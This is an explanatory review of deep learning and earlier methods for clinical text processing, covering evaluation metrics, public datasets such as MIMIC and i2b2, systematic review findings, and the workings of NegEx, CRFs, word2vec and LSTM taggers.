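# Deep learning for clinical text: what systematic reviews found about performance, interpretability and reporting

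## Clinical notes, the tasks set for software, and how results are scored

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is the use of software to read text that clinicians write while caring for patients, such as progress notes, radiology reports and discharge letters. Hospitals keep this text in the electronic health record (EHR), a patient's digital file, alongside coded fields such as laboratory values and billing codes. *Neural Natural Language Processing for Unstructured Data in Electronic Health Records* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that free text makes up about 80% of EHR data. This text often includes information that the coded fields lack, such as why a doctor stopped a drug or what the team suspected but had not yet confirmed.

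Early systems used hand-written rules or statistical models with input features designed by hand. From about 2014, researchers turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers that learn their own features from examples. More recently, they have adopted large language models, which generate text and can perform tasks described in written instructions. Reviewers have surveyed this literature many times, asking how accurate the systems are, whether anyone can explain their decisions, and whether the studies report enough detail for others to check the work.

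### A note and its difficulties

Here is an invented progress note from a patient's third day in hospital:

> 71F w/ MS, adm w/ PNA. No chest pain. New rash after ceftriaxone, abx stopped this am. Home metoprlol continued. A/P: PNA, improving. Continue ceftriaxone. CXR pending.

A 71-year-old woman with "MS" came in with pneumonia. She has no chest pain. She developed a rash after the antibiotic ceftriaxone, so the team stopped it this morning. She still takes metoprolol, a heart drug. The note's author copied the "A/P" (assessment and plan) and everything after it from the previous day's note.

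The abbreviations are the most visible problem. A program with a word list can handle "PNA" easily enough, but "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and in a drug list it can mean morphine sulfate. A human reader might lean slightly towards mitral stenosis because of the metoprolol, and software has to learn to use such hints. A program that searches for "chest pain" will also find it in "no chest pain" and count the woman among patients who have it. The program must detect that "no" applies to these words and not to the rash in the next sentence. A dictionary lookup will miss the misspelt "metoprlol", and the misspelling may be new to a system that treats each distinct string of letters as a separate word.

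The pasted plan also contradicts the rest of the note, and nothing in the plain text marks "Continue ceftriaxone" as yesterday's decision. Such copying is common. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million notes in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) examined 60,127 notes from one intensive care unit. In the notes by resident physicians, half of the text was copied, only 16% was typed or dictated, and the rest came from templates. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 of the notes with laboratory results, drug records and orders, and found at least one error in 86% of them. Most of the errors were omissions and only one person did the checking, so the exact rate is uncertain.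 About a tenth of the errors were statements that had once been true, like the ceftriaxone plan, so software that reads such a note perfectly can still extract a false fact from it.

### Four tasks

Text classification gives a whole document a label from a fixed list. For the invented note, the question might be whether the patient has pneumonia (yes) or whether she smokes (unknown). One of the first public tests in the field, in 2006, was to classify patients by smoking status, with five classes: past smoker, current smoker, smoker, non-smoker and unknown.

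Named entity recognition (NER) marks words that name things of a given type. If the types are problem, treatment and test, a correct system marks "MS", "PNA", "chest pain" and "new rash" as problems, "ceftriaxone", "abx" and "metoprlol" as treatments, and "CXR" as a test. It marks "chest pain" even though the patient has none. A later step, assertion classification, classifies each problem as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or belonging to someone else, such as a relative. De-identification, which removes names, dates and other identifying details before a hospital shares its notes, is also a form of NER.

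Relation extraction links the marked phrases. Here ceftriaxone causes the rash, and the patient received it for her pneumonia. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* describes a widely used annotation scheme from 2010 that separates treatments that improve, worsen or cause a problem from treatments that doctors give for it or withhold because of it. The scheme covers only relations within one sentence, so it would capture the link between ceftriaxone and the rash but miss the one between "PNA, improving" and "Continue ceftriaxone".

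Medical coding assigns International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, the standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, to a patient's whole stay. It is a form of text classification in which each stay can receive many codes at once, and the number of possible codes sets it apart from other classification tasks. *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models* (2024) uses a version of one common data set with 47,724 discharge summaries for training, 3,372 for testing and 8,922 possible codes. Coding is a practical task for researchers because hospitals have already assigned the codes for billing, so nobody needs to label the documents again. However, billing codes are an imperfect record of what was wrong with the patient.

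### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a set of notes contains 100 true mentions of drugs. A system marks 90 phrases as drugs, and 80 of them are right. Precision is the share of the system's findings that are right, 80/90 or 0.89. Recall is the share of the true items that it finds, 80/100 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A system with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure when software is looking for something rare. If those 100 drug names are among 10,000 words, software that marks nothing has an accuracy of about 99%.

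F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit how a system will be used. A team that screens notes for dangerous drug reactions will usually accept false alarms to avoid misses. Scores also depend on the unit counted. In the drug example the unit is a mention, whereas *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases* counts whole documents that report a positive diagnosis. A system that finds a clot in one sentence and overlooks it in the next still gets full credit for the document.

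Scores for phrases also depend on what counts as a match. If the annotator marked "new rash" and the system marked "rash", strict (exact) matching counts two errors, a false finding and a missed mention, while lenient (partial) matching accepts any overlap and counts a success. In the earlier example of 90 marked phrases, if 6 of the 10 wrong ones overlap a true drug mention that the system would otherwise have missed, lenient matching counts 86 as right. For the same system output, precision then rises to 0.96, recall to 0.86 and F1 from 0.84 to 0.91.

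When there are several labels, someone has to combine their scores. A micro average pools all the decisions and computes one score. A macro average computes a score for each label and then takes the plain mean, so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Take a system that assigns two diagnoses, one common and one rare:

| Diagnosis | True cases | Cases the system assigns | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
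| Pneumonia | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Sarcoidosis | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Micro average | 1,010 | 1,010 | 902 | 0.89 |
| Macro average | | | | 0.55 |

Both averages are correct. The micro average suits a hospital that wants to know how many codes a clerk will have to fix, but it would badly mislead a researcher searching for patients with sarcoidosis. Even "macro F1" is ambiguous, since some researchers average the F1 scores and others average precision and recall first, and published macro averages also contain plain errors. *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing*, a review of systems that look for drug side effects in patient records, reports that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5. Few of the papers it covers state which formula they used, and some don't state whether the average is micro or macro or whether matching was strict or lenient, so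 their F1 scores are hard to interpret.

### Reference standards and test sets

Every one of these scores compares the software with a reference standard, the labels that human annotators have given to the same text. The annotators disagree with one another, and a study should report by how much. Raw agreement flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

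κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of cases on which the two annotators agree, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. For example, two nurses each read 100 notes and decide whether the patient has chest pain. Each answers yes for ten notes, five of which are the same. They agree on 90 notes, so P(A) is 0.90. By chance both would say yes 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and no 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90), so P(E) is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, so their 90% agreement is fairly weak once chance is taken into account. On the usual scale, which *An annotated corpus of clinical trial publications supporting schema-based relational information extraction* sets out, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

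Kappa is poorly suited to phrase annotation because there is no clear way to count the phrases that both annotators correctly left unmarked. Studies of NER therefore often treat one annotator's labels as correct and compute the other's F1 against them. In the radiology study, a linguist and a physician both annotated ten reports, and their agreement was 77.3 out of 100 with exact matching and 87.8 with inexact matching. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement was about where phrases begin and end. Software with an exact-match F1 of 0.77 on those reports would agree with the physician about as well as the linguist did.

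The number of annotators needed depends on how the reference standard will be used. *A reliability study for evaluating information extraction* (1999) found that one physician of proven reliability could produce a standard good enough for measuring a system's overall performance, but that judging the system case by case would take six.

Developers fit a system on a training set and score it on a separate test set. Many also hold back a development set for choosing between versions, so that the test set is used only at the end. Keeping these sets separate is harder with clinical text because notes can contain text copied from earlier notes. If a patient's second-day note is in the training set and the third-day note is in the test set, much of the test text also appears in the training data, so it is safer to divide the data by patient.

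Even a clean test set usually comes from the same hospital as the training data. External validation means testing a system on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Hospitals differ in their templates, abbreviations and phrasing, and a model can learn these differences along with the medical content. Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, reviewed 110 studies and found that most had used only notes from the researchers' own institutions. They cite five studies in which performance fell significantly when a model trained at one institution was tested on notes from another.

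A later experiment shows roughly how large the drop can be. Zitu and colleagues, whose results appear in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, looked for links between drugs and side effects in notes from Ohio State University and in a public collection from Boston. The best model trained and tested on the Boston notes reached an F1 of 0.87. ClinicalBERT, a neural network pretrained on clinical text, reached 0.78 on the Boston notes after training on the Ohio notes, and 0.74 on the Ohio notes after training on the Boston ones. The two collections differ in patients, drugs and hospitals, so differences in how hospitals write notes may explain only part of the drop.

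### MIMIC and the shared tasks

Privacy law keeps most clinical text inside the hospital that produced it, and removing identifying details is slow and expensive. A very large share of the research has therefore relied on a small number of public collections.

The best-known dataset is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built from the records of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the third version, which covers 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012, with linked notes, laboratory results, drug records and billing codes. Anyone may use it after completing a course on research with human participants and signing an agreement not to try to identify patients.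 Because the records are de-identified, every stay appears to take place between 2100 and 2200, and patients over 89 appear to be more than 300 years old.

*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) documents a later release by the same group, which adds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports from the same hospital. Three underscores replace each name or other identifier, so a model trained on these notes learns from text with gaps that are absent from the notes clinicians use.

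The field also relies on a series of public competitions, or shared tasks. The organisers release annotated notes, teams use them to build systems, and all the systems are scored the same way on a common test set. i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), a research centre in Boston, began the series in 2006, and it continues at Harvard Medical School as n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges). According to n2c2's *Past Challenges*, the topics have included smoking status, obesity, medications, relations, the order of events in time, heart disease and psychiatry. Researchers can keep using the data after a competition ends. For example, the 2010 notes, annotated for problems, treatments and tests, are part of *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for large language models.

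Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2021), in *A Scoping Review of Publicly Available Language Tasks*, counted 47 public clinical NLP tasks from 2007 to 2021, 15 of which drew on MIMIC. The data came mainly from large urban teaching hospitals, where trainees write many of the notes. Discharge summaries were the most common document type. These are detailed, but doctors write them when the stay is over, so a high score on them is weak evidence that software will help during the stay. None of the papers justified its sample size.

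Shared data often makes results comparable, but not always. The i2b2 2010 collection began with 871 annotated documents from three institutions and no longer includes those from the University of Pittsburgh. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that 170 notes remain for training and 256 for testing, so two papers can both report a score on "i2b2 2010" and have used different test sets. Researchers using MIMIC have often made their own selections from it. Goodwin and Demner-Fushman (2022), in *Clinical Language Understanding Evaluation (CLUE)*, built a benchmark with fixed divisions of the data because differing splits and metrics had made it hard to tell which method was best.

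The collections also overlap. The 505 discharge summaries in the 2018 n2c2 task on drug side effects come from MIMIC-III, and Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* that almost all the language models trained on clinical text had used MIMIC-III. The training data for such a model may therefore include the test notes, though not their labels. The 2022 n2c2 competition asked teams to extract social circumstances, such as a patient's housing or employment. One of its three subtasks tested transfer through external validation in the strict sense, with systems trained on MIMIC notes and tested on notes from the University of Washington.

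### Kinds of review, and what a count of papers shows

A systematic review starts from a fixed question and searches named databases with a published query. The reviewers then apply inclusion criteria set in advance, appraise the studies that pass, and extract the same information from each. Spasic and Nenadic searched on 8 August 2018 and found 389 candidate articles. Screening left 149, and they dropped another 39 that did not describe their data or methods well enough, leaving 110. A review can only cover work available when the search was run, so this one includes no models that appeared after August 2018.

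A scoping review searches in much the same way but aims to map who has studied what in a field, and with which data. It often skips the appraisal of quality. Gao and colleagues skipped it because the tasks and metrics were too varied. A narrative review, such as that of Wornow and colleagues, does not claim to be based on a complete search. A meta-analysis is a statistical step that can follow a systematic review. It pools the numerical results of several studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise results. It needs studies that measured roughly the same thing, which are rare in clinical NLP. As recently as June 2026, *Natural language processing to enhance rheumatoid arthritis care in clinical studies* found the studies of this single disease too different for direct comparison or meta-analysis.

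Most reviews count papers. These counts can show which methods researchers chose, which data they used and what they left out of their papers, but they are poor evidence of how well a method works. If most of 212 papers on deep learning use one kind of network, that network was popular, but this may be because it performed well or because its code was easy to get. Counting the papers that report an improvement is not much better, since a team has less reason to publish when its new model performs worse than the old one.

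Reviews also differ on which task is most common because they cover different sets of papers. Text classification is the most common in Spasic and Nenadic's 110 studies. Entity recognition leads among Gao and colleagues' public tasks and in the 107 British studies that *A survey on clinical natural language processing in the United Kingdom* covers, at 31.8% against 27.1% for classification.

A systematic review's inclusion criteria can hide how often publications fail to evaluate their software. *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts* reviewed software that links phrases in notes to standard medical terms. All 77 studies it included had evaluated their algorithm, but the reviewers had excluded 68 other publications because they contained no evaluation.

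## Rules and hand-built features, to 2017

Before neural networks, developers of clinical software relied on hand-written rules, on statistical models with hand-built features, or on a mixture of the two.

### A dictionary and a negation rule

Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues described NegEx, a short set of rules for deciding whether a finding is absent, in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001). A system of this kind first splits the note into sentences and removes the punctuation. It then looks for terms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large thesaurus that links different names for the same medical concept. It chooses the longest match, such as "nonspecific viral rash" over "rash", and replaces the matched words with a code.

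Next, the software searches the sentence for negation phrases. NegEx's list of 35 includes some that the software ignores, such as "gram-negative", which describes a type of bacterium, and "not ruled out", which is a double negative. The others, such as "no" or "without", negate any coded term with at most five words in between. Depending on the phrase, the negated term comes before or after it.

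In the invented progress note, NegEx therefore marks the chest pain in "No chest pain" as absent. It still marks the rash as present because the rash is mentioned in the next sentence, and NegEx never applies a negation across a sentence boundary.

The five-word window can mark a finding as absent when it is present. Chapman and colleagues give the example "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia". Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia" (a fast heart rhythm), so if both findings are in the dictionary, the published rule marks both as absent. A later algorithm, ConText, uses words such as "but" to end the negation early, as *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* explains.

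Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences from intensive care discharge summaries. It identified 267 of the 343 findings that physicians had judged absent, a recall of 0.78, with a precision of 0.84. The university's older rule had six phrases and negated everything up to the end of the sentence. In sentences that contained a negation phrase, the older rule had better recall than NegEx (0.88 against 0.82) but a precision of only 0.68. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", produced 82% of NegEx's correct negations, because doctors word their negative findings in few ways.

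### Word features and the conditional random field

A statistical tagger treats entity recognition as labelling each word in turn. The usual labels are B for the beginning of a phrase, I for a word inside it and O for a word outside any phrase. An engineer decides what the model receives about each word. For a sentence from the invented note, the input might look like this:

| Word | Spelling | Neighbours | Dictionary match | Correct label |
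|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | capital letter | (start), rash | none | B-problem |
| rash | lower case | new, after | symptom | I-problem |
| after | lower case | rash, ceftriaxone | none | O |
| ceftriaxone | ends in "-one" | after, (end) | drug | B-treatment |

Each entry is a feature. *Using machine learning for concept extraction on clinical documents* (Torii, Wagholikar and Liu, 2011) used features of these kinds, along with parts of speech. Its dictionary features record overlapping matches, so in "aortic valve stenosis" all three words receive a disease feature and the first two also receive a body-part feature. A dictionary match is one piece of evidence among many, whereas in a rule-based system it determines the answer.

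Labels also depend on each other. In the 2010 i2b2/VA data, "chest pain" is a problem, "chest x-ray" is a test and "chest tube" is a treatment, so the right label for "chest" depends on the label of the next word. A conditional random field (CRF), which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in 2001, handles this by scoring the whole sequence of labels at once:

p(y | x) = exp( Σₜ Σₖ λₖ fₖ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ, x, t) ) / Z(x)

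Here x is the sentence, y is one possible sequence of labels and t is a position in the sentence. Each fₖ combines a feature with a label or a pair of neighbouring labels, and equals 1 when that combination occurs at t and 0 otherwise. For example, one fₖ equals 1 if the current word is "tube" and its label is I-treatment. The weight λₖ sets how strongly the combination counts for or against the sequence. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the exponential term over every possible sequence, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

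Suppose a model labels "chest tube" and, for simplicity, can only choose between problem and treatment. "Chest" has a weight of 1.0 for starting a problem and 0.5 for starting a treatment. "Tube" has a weight of −1.0 for continuing a problem and 2.0 for continuing a treatment. Staying within one type adds 1.0 to the score, and switching type in the middle of a phrase subtracts 5.0 from it.

| "chest" | "tube" | Score | Probability |
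|---|---|---|---|
| B-problem | I-problem | 1.0 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | 0.08 |
| B-treatment | I-treatment | 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.5 | 0.92 |
| B-problem | I-treatment | 1.0 + 2.0 − 5.0 = −2.0 | under 0.01 |
| B-treatment | I-problem | 0.5 − 1.0 − 5.0 = −5.5 | under 0.01 |

Judged by its own weights, "chest" looks like a problem. The evidence from "tube" overturns that because the model scores the two labels together.

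Training a conditional random field (CRF) adjusts its weights to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. With three types of phrase there are seven labels, so a ten-word sentence has more than 280 million possible label sequences. Software can find the best one without listing them all, because a sequence's score is a sum of terms that each involve only two neighbouring labels. CRFs remained in use after networks began to replace hand-built features. *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF for Clinical Concept Extraction* (2016), for example, puts a CRF on top of a recurrent network that learns its own features.

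### The 2010 i2b2/VA task

In the concept extraction task of the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, teams had to mark every problem, test and treatment in a set of hospital notes. Torii and colleagues describe a training set of 349 discharge summaries and progress notes, in which annotators had marked 11,968 problems, 7,369 tests and 8,500 treatments. The test set was larger, with about 45,000 marked phrases.

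A team from the National Research Council of Canada won with an F1 of 0.852 under exact matching and 0.924 under partial matching. Its system was a semi-Markov model, a relative of the CRF that scores whole phrases instead of single words. The team also used Brown clustering, which groups words that occur in similar contexts in unlabelled text. If a drug name is missing from the training notes but shares a cluster with names that occur there, the cluster still provides some evidence about it. The clusters raised this system's F1 by only 0.0014. The team's institute, NRC-IIT (2011), said in announcing the result that its systems used many more features than those of its competitors. This is the winner's own account, but it fits the way engineers improved such systems, by adding many weakly informative features.

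Torii and colleagues entered a tagger they had built to find gene names and quickly adapted to clinical text, and it scored 0.813. A standard method with a good set of annotated notes could therefore achieve much of the winning score, and the extra engineering added about four points.

Torii and colleagues found that dictionaries alone did far worse than their best taggers, which had F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.89 across the hospitals and the three types of phrase. When they compiled dictionaries from the annotated phrases and searched the notes for matches, F1 for problems ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on where the dictionary and the notes came from. The training notes contain 6,009 different problem phrases, nearly 80% of which occur only once, so any list taken from one set of notes will miss many phrases in another.

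The 0.852 is not directly comparable with most later results on "i2b2 2010", which come from the smaller test set without the Pittsburgh notes.

### What the reviews counted

Statistical models dominated the top of the 2010 ranking, but most researchers working with clinical text were still writing rules. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Concept Extraction*, searched for papers published between January 2009 and June 2019. They screened 6,686 and kept 228 that extracted concepts from English-language health records and either presented a new method or applied an existing one to a new problem. They also separated papers that used shared-task data from those that worked directly with a hospital's own records:

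| Papers | Number | Rules | Statistical | Hybrid | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 228 | 48% | 22% | 22% | 8% |
| Shared-task data | 63 | 35% | 18% | 32% | 15% |
| Hospital records | 165 | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |

"Statistical" here means machine learning without deep neural networks. Fu and colleagues suggest that learned methods were more common in shared tasks partly because the organisers supply annotated notes, whereas hospital teams have to produce their own. Neural networks account for only 8% of the papers, but by June 2019 they had the best scores on six of the eight public tasks the review lists.

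Of the 51 hybrid systems, 31 used the output of their rules as features for a statistical model, much as Torii and colleagues' tagger used dictionary matches.

*Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes on Chronic Diseases* (Sheikhalishahi, Miotto and colleagues, 2019) found an even stronger preference for rules. Of the 106 papers it reviewed, dating from January 2007 to February 2018, 74 (70%) used rule-based methods. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, were in 18 papers, naive Bayes classifiers in 11 and CRFs in seven. Only three papers (3%) used deep neural networks. In one of those, other software extracted medical terms from the notes and summarised them as topics, which the network received instead of the text.

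These counts overlap because many papers used several methods, so they don't give a single share for statistical models. In 24 papers, researchers compared rules with machine learning, typically using the rules as the baseline, so some of the 74 papers include rules only for comparison. The review also covered almost only journal articles, and new methods tend to reach journals late. When Sheikhalishahi and colleagues searched a preprint server for deep learning on clinical notes, they found 13 papers from 2016 and 19 from 2017.

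Two other reviews from these years are more useful as catalogues. Kreimeyer, Foster and colleagues, in *Natural language processing systems for capturing and standardizing unstructured clinical information* (2017), reviewed more than 7,000 publications and summarised 71 systems. A list like this gives the same weight to a system used by hundreds of hospitals as to one never used outside its laboratory. In 2018, Wang and colleagues surveyed applications of clinical information extraction. Fu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that survey, refer readers to it for individual systems and focus on how developers build them.

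### Were these systems easier to explain?

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues attribute the popularity of simple methods to how easily people can interpret their predictions. They infer this from the counts, and they also offer other reasons, such as the small amount of training data that naive Bayes needs. Still, interpretability is a plausible reason for the popularity of rules. NegEx missed several negated mentions of bleeding and seizures, and Chapman and colleagues traced most of these errors to the list of exceptions, where they had put "no further" and similar phrases. Anyone who reads English can understand that mistake, and moving a few lines from one list to another would correct it.

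A CRF is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues class linear models as interpretable by design, and a CRF's score is a weighted sum, so an engineer can print every term that contributed to a label. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words, with features for the current, previous and next word and seven labels, gives 420,000 possible weights before anyone adds spelling or dictionary features. The features also overlap. The word "hypertension", its prefix "hyper-", its suffix "-ion" and its dictionary match occur together. Training divides the weight among them in ways that may have no medical meaning, so a small weight on the dictionary match doesn't show that the match is unimportant. Brown clusters add to the difficulty because they are groups of words without names or definitions.

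So the difficulty of explaining accurate systems predates deep learning. Rule-based systems were not always transparent either. cTAKES, an open-source system from the Mayo Clinic, looks terms up in a dictionary and applies NegEx, but trained statistical models first split the text into sentences and find the noun phrases. If one of those models makes a mistake, the output will be wrong even though the rules are readable. Readable rules can also be inaccurate, as the sinus tachycardia example shows.

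### Expert labour and transfer between hospitals

Developing rules takes repeated effort from medical experts. Fu and colleagues describe a typical cycle in which developers run the rules on annotated notes, experts examine the false alarms and misses, and the developers revise the rules until the score is good enough. One advantage of rules is that someone can edit them when a clinical definition changes, whereas a statistical model may need new training data.

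With statistical models, much of the labour goes into annotation, which *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction* (Wagholikar, Torii and colleagues, 2013) describes as expensive and laborious. Fu and colleagues found 18 papers that described in detail how a reference standard was built. The median size was 251 documents, and more than half of the teams used two annotators and a third person to settle disagreements. In the 2009 i2b2 medication task, the organisers annotated only 17 of the 696 summaries they released for development. The winning team annotated 145 summaries itself and trained a CRF and a support vector machine on them. Ten of the top 20 systems relied on rules. A year later, when every team had access to hundreds of annotated notes, nearly all of the best systems used machine learning.

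Combining rules with machine learning could save some annotation. Torii and colleagues report that, on the 2009 data, another team's support vector machine had an F1 of 0.81 for medication names on its own and 0.92 when combined with a rule-based system. A tagger only marks "PNA" as a problem, but hospitals usually want the standard code for pneumonia. A rule-based system with a dictionary finds the phrase and its code in one step, which may help explain why rules remained common in hospitals. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* still used a simple negation window in 2026.

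Both approaches performed worse on text from new sources. In *Negation's Not Solved*, Wu, Miller and colleagues (2013) tested a later version of NegEx and a trained classifier on four collections of medical text. NegEx had an F1 of 0.953 on reports from Pittsburgh, where Chapman and colleagues had developed it, but only 0.623 on notes from the Mayo Clinic and Group Health, a Seattle health care provider. The classifier reached 0.935 on the Mayo and Group Health notes when trained on other notes from the same collection, but only 0.586 to 0.747 when trained on any one of the other three collections.

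Besides differences in clinical writing, part of the cause is that the four groups of annotators followed different guidelines, for example on which phrases to mark and whether a word like "afebrile" (without fever) counts as a negation. A system can therefore interpret a sentence correctly and still lose points if it was built to guidelines other than the test set's.

This may also be why adding data from elsewhere had mixed results. Torii and colleagues generally got better and more robust taggers by pooling notes from different hospitals, all annotated under the 2010 i2b2/VA guidelines. Wu and colleagues' classifier reached an F1 of 0.935 on the Mayo and Group Health notes when trained on that collection alone, but only 0.897 when trained on all four of their collections.

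## Word vectors and recurrent networks, 2014 to 2018

From about 2014, researchers increasingly used neural networks to learn which properties of a word mattered, instead of choosing them in advance and building features by hand. Software first learned a word vector, a list of numbers for each word, from unlabelled text. A network then learned to combine these vectors across a sentence or a whole note. To mark phrases, researchers usually used a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, with a conditional random field (CRF) as its last layer.

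### Word vectors

A CRF with hand-built features treats "metoprolol" and "atenolol" as unrelated unless a dictionary or a shared ending connects them. A word embedding, or word vector, represents each word as a list of numbers, often 50 to 300 of them, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The most popular way to learn these vectors was word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013.

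Word2vec learns by predicting words from their surroundings. Its skip-gram version takes one word and predicts the words around it, while its other version, continuous bag-of-words, predicts a word from its neighbours. Given "started metoprolol 25 mg daily" and a window of two words on each side, a skip-gram model has to predict "started", "25" and "mg" from "metoprolol". Over a text of T words, training maximises the average log probability of the true neighbours:

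(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

Here j runs over the positions in the window, apart from 0. Each word has two vectors, v for its appearances in the centre of the window and u for its appearances as a neighbour. The probability of a neighbour o given a central word c is

p(o | c) = exp(u(o) · v(c)) / Σ exp(u(w) · v(c))

where the sum covers every word w in the vocabulary. The dot product u · v is large when the two vectors point the same way. Computing that sum for every word in a large text is slow, so word2vec usually replaces the log probability with a cheaper objective, negative sampling. For each true pair, it draws a few random words r and maximises

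log σ(u(o) · v(c)) + Σ log σ(−u(r) · v(c))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the true neighbour "mg" has a dot product of 2 with "metoprolol", and a random word, "umbilical", has a dot product of 1. The first term is log 0.88, or −0.13, and the second is log 0.27, or −1.31. The second is much further from its maximum of zero, so this training step mostly pushes "umbilical" and "metoprolol" apart. Since "atenolol" has much the same neighbours as "metoprolol", the two drugs end up with similar vectors. So does the misspelling "metoprlol", if it occurs often enough.

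Training word vectors requires no labels, so researchers can use millions of unannotated notes. But word2vec gives each spelling a single vector, so the vector for "MS" blends multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis and morphine, whichever the note's writer meant. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" also tend to get similar vectors, because doctors write about high and low blood pressure in similar sentences.

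### The memory cell

A network still has to combine the vectors. The simplest recurrent network, as *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF for Clinical Concept Extraction* sets it out, updates a hidden state h at each word:

hₜ = f(Uxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁)

The vector of the current word is xₜ, and hₜ₋₁ is the state left by the previous word. U and V are tables of weights that the network learns in training and reuses at every position, and f applies the function σ to each number. The state can in principle carry information from the start of a sentence to its end, but the influence of an early word usually fades with each update, and the network relies too much on the latest words.

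The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a memory cell c and three gates that control it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Entity recognition from clinical texts via recurrent neural network*, used this version:

| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + V₁cₜ₋₁ + b₁) |
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + V₂cₜ₋₁ + b₂) |
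| Memory cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + V₄cₜ + b₄) |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) |

W, U, V and b are learned weights, ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and tanh maps a value into the range from −1 to 1. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate how much new content to add, and the output gate how much of the memory to pass to the rest of the network.

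Suppose a number in the memory is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.6 and the new content is 0.5. The number then becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02. With an output gate of 0.7, the hidden state is 0.7 × tanh(1.02), or 0.54. Over 20 words, a forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 82% of a stored value, whereas one that stays at 0.5 preserves about a millionth. The network learns from its training examples when to keep a value and when to let it fade.

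An LSTM that runs from left to right processes "chest" before it reaches the next word, which could be "pain" or "tube". Taggers therefore normally use a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which runs one LSTM in each direction and joins their hidden states at every word.

### One phrase through the model

"New rash after ceftriaxone", from the invented progress note, would pass through the tagger of Liu and colleagues as follows.

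The tagger first looks up a 50-number vector for each of the four words. Word2vec learned these vectors from Wikipedia and from MEDLINE, a database of medical research abstracts. A small LSTM also processes each word letter by letter in both directions, and the tagger appends its output to the word vector. The LSTM can pick up prefixes and suffixes, which provides some information about words missing from word2vec's training text. In the experiments, adding it let the tagger find the test "URINE" in a line with little context, which otherwise contained only a date and a time.

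Next, the two sentence-level LSTMs process the four vectors. When the forward LSTM reaches "rash", its state reflects "New". When the backward LSTM reaches "rash", its state reflects "ceftriaxone" and "after". The word "New" could begin many phrases, and only the backward LSTM has already processed "rash" when it reaches "New".

The CRF then receives the joined states in place of hand-built features. Besides B, I and O, Liu and colleagues used E for the last word of a phrase and S for a one-word phrase. The correct sequence for the "New rash" example is B-problem, E-problem, O, S-treatment. A layer that labelled each word separately could assign O to "New" and E-problem to "rash", marking the end of a phrase that has no beginning. The CRF scores whole sequences and can learn to give this one a low score.

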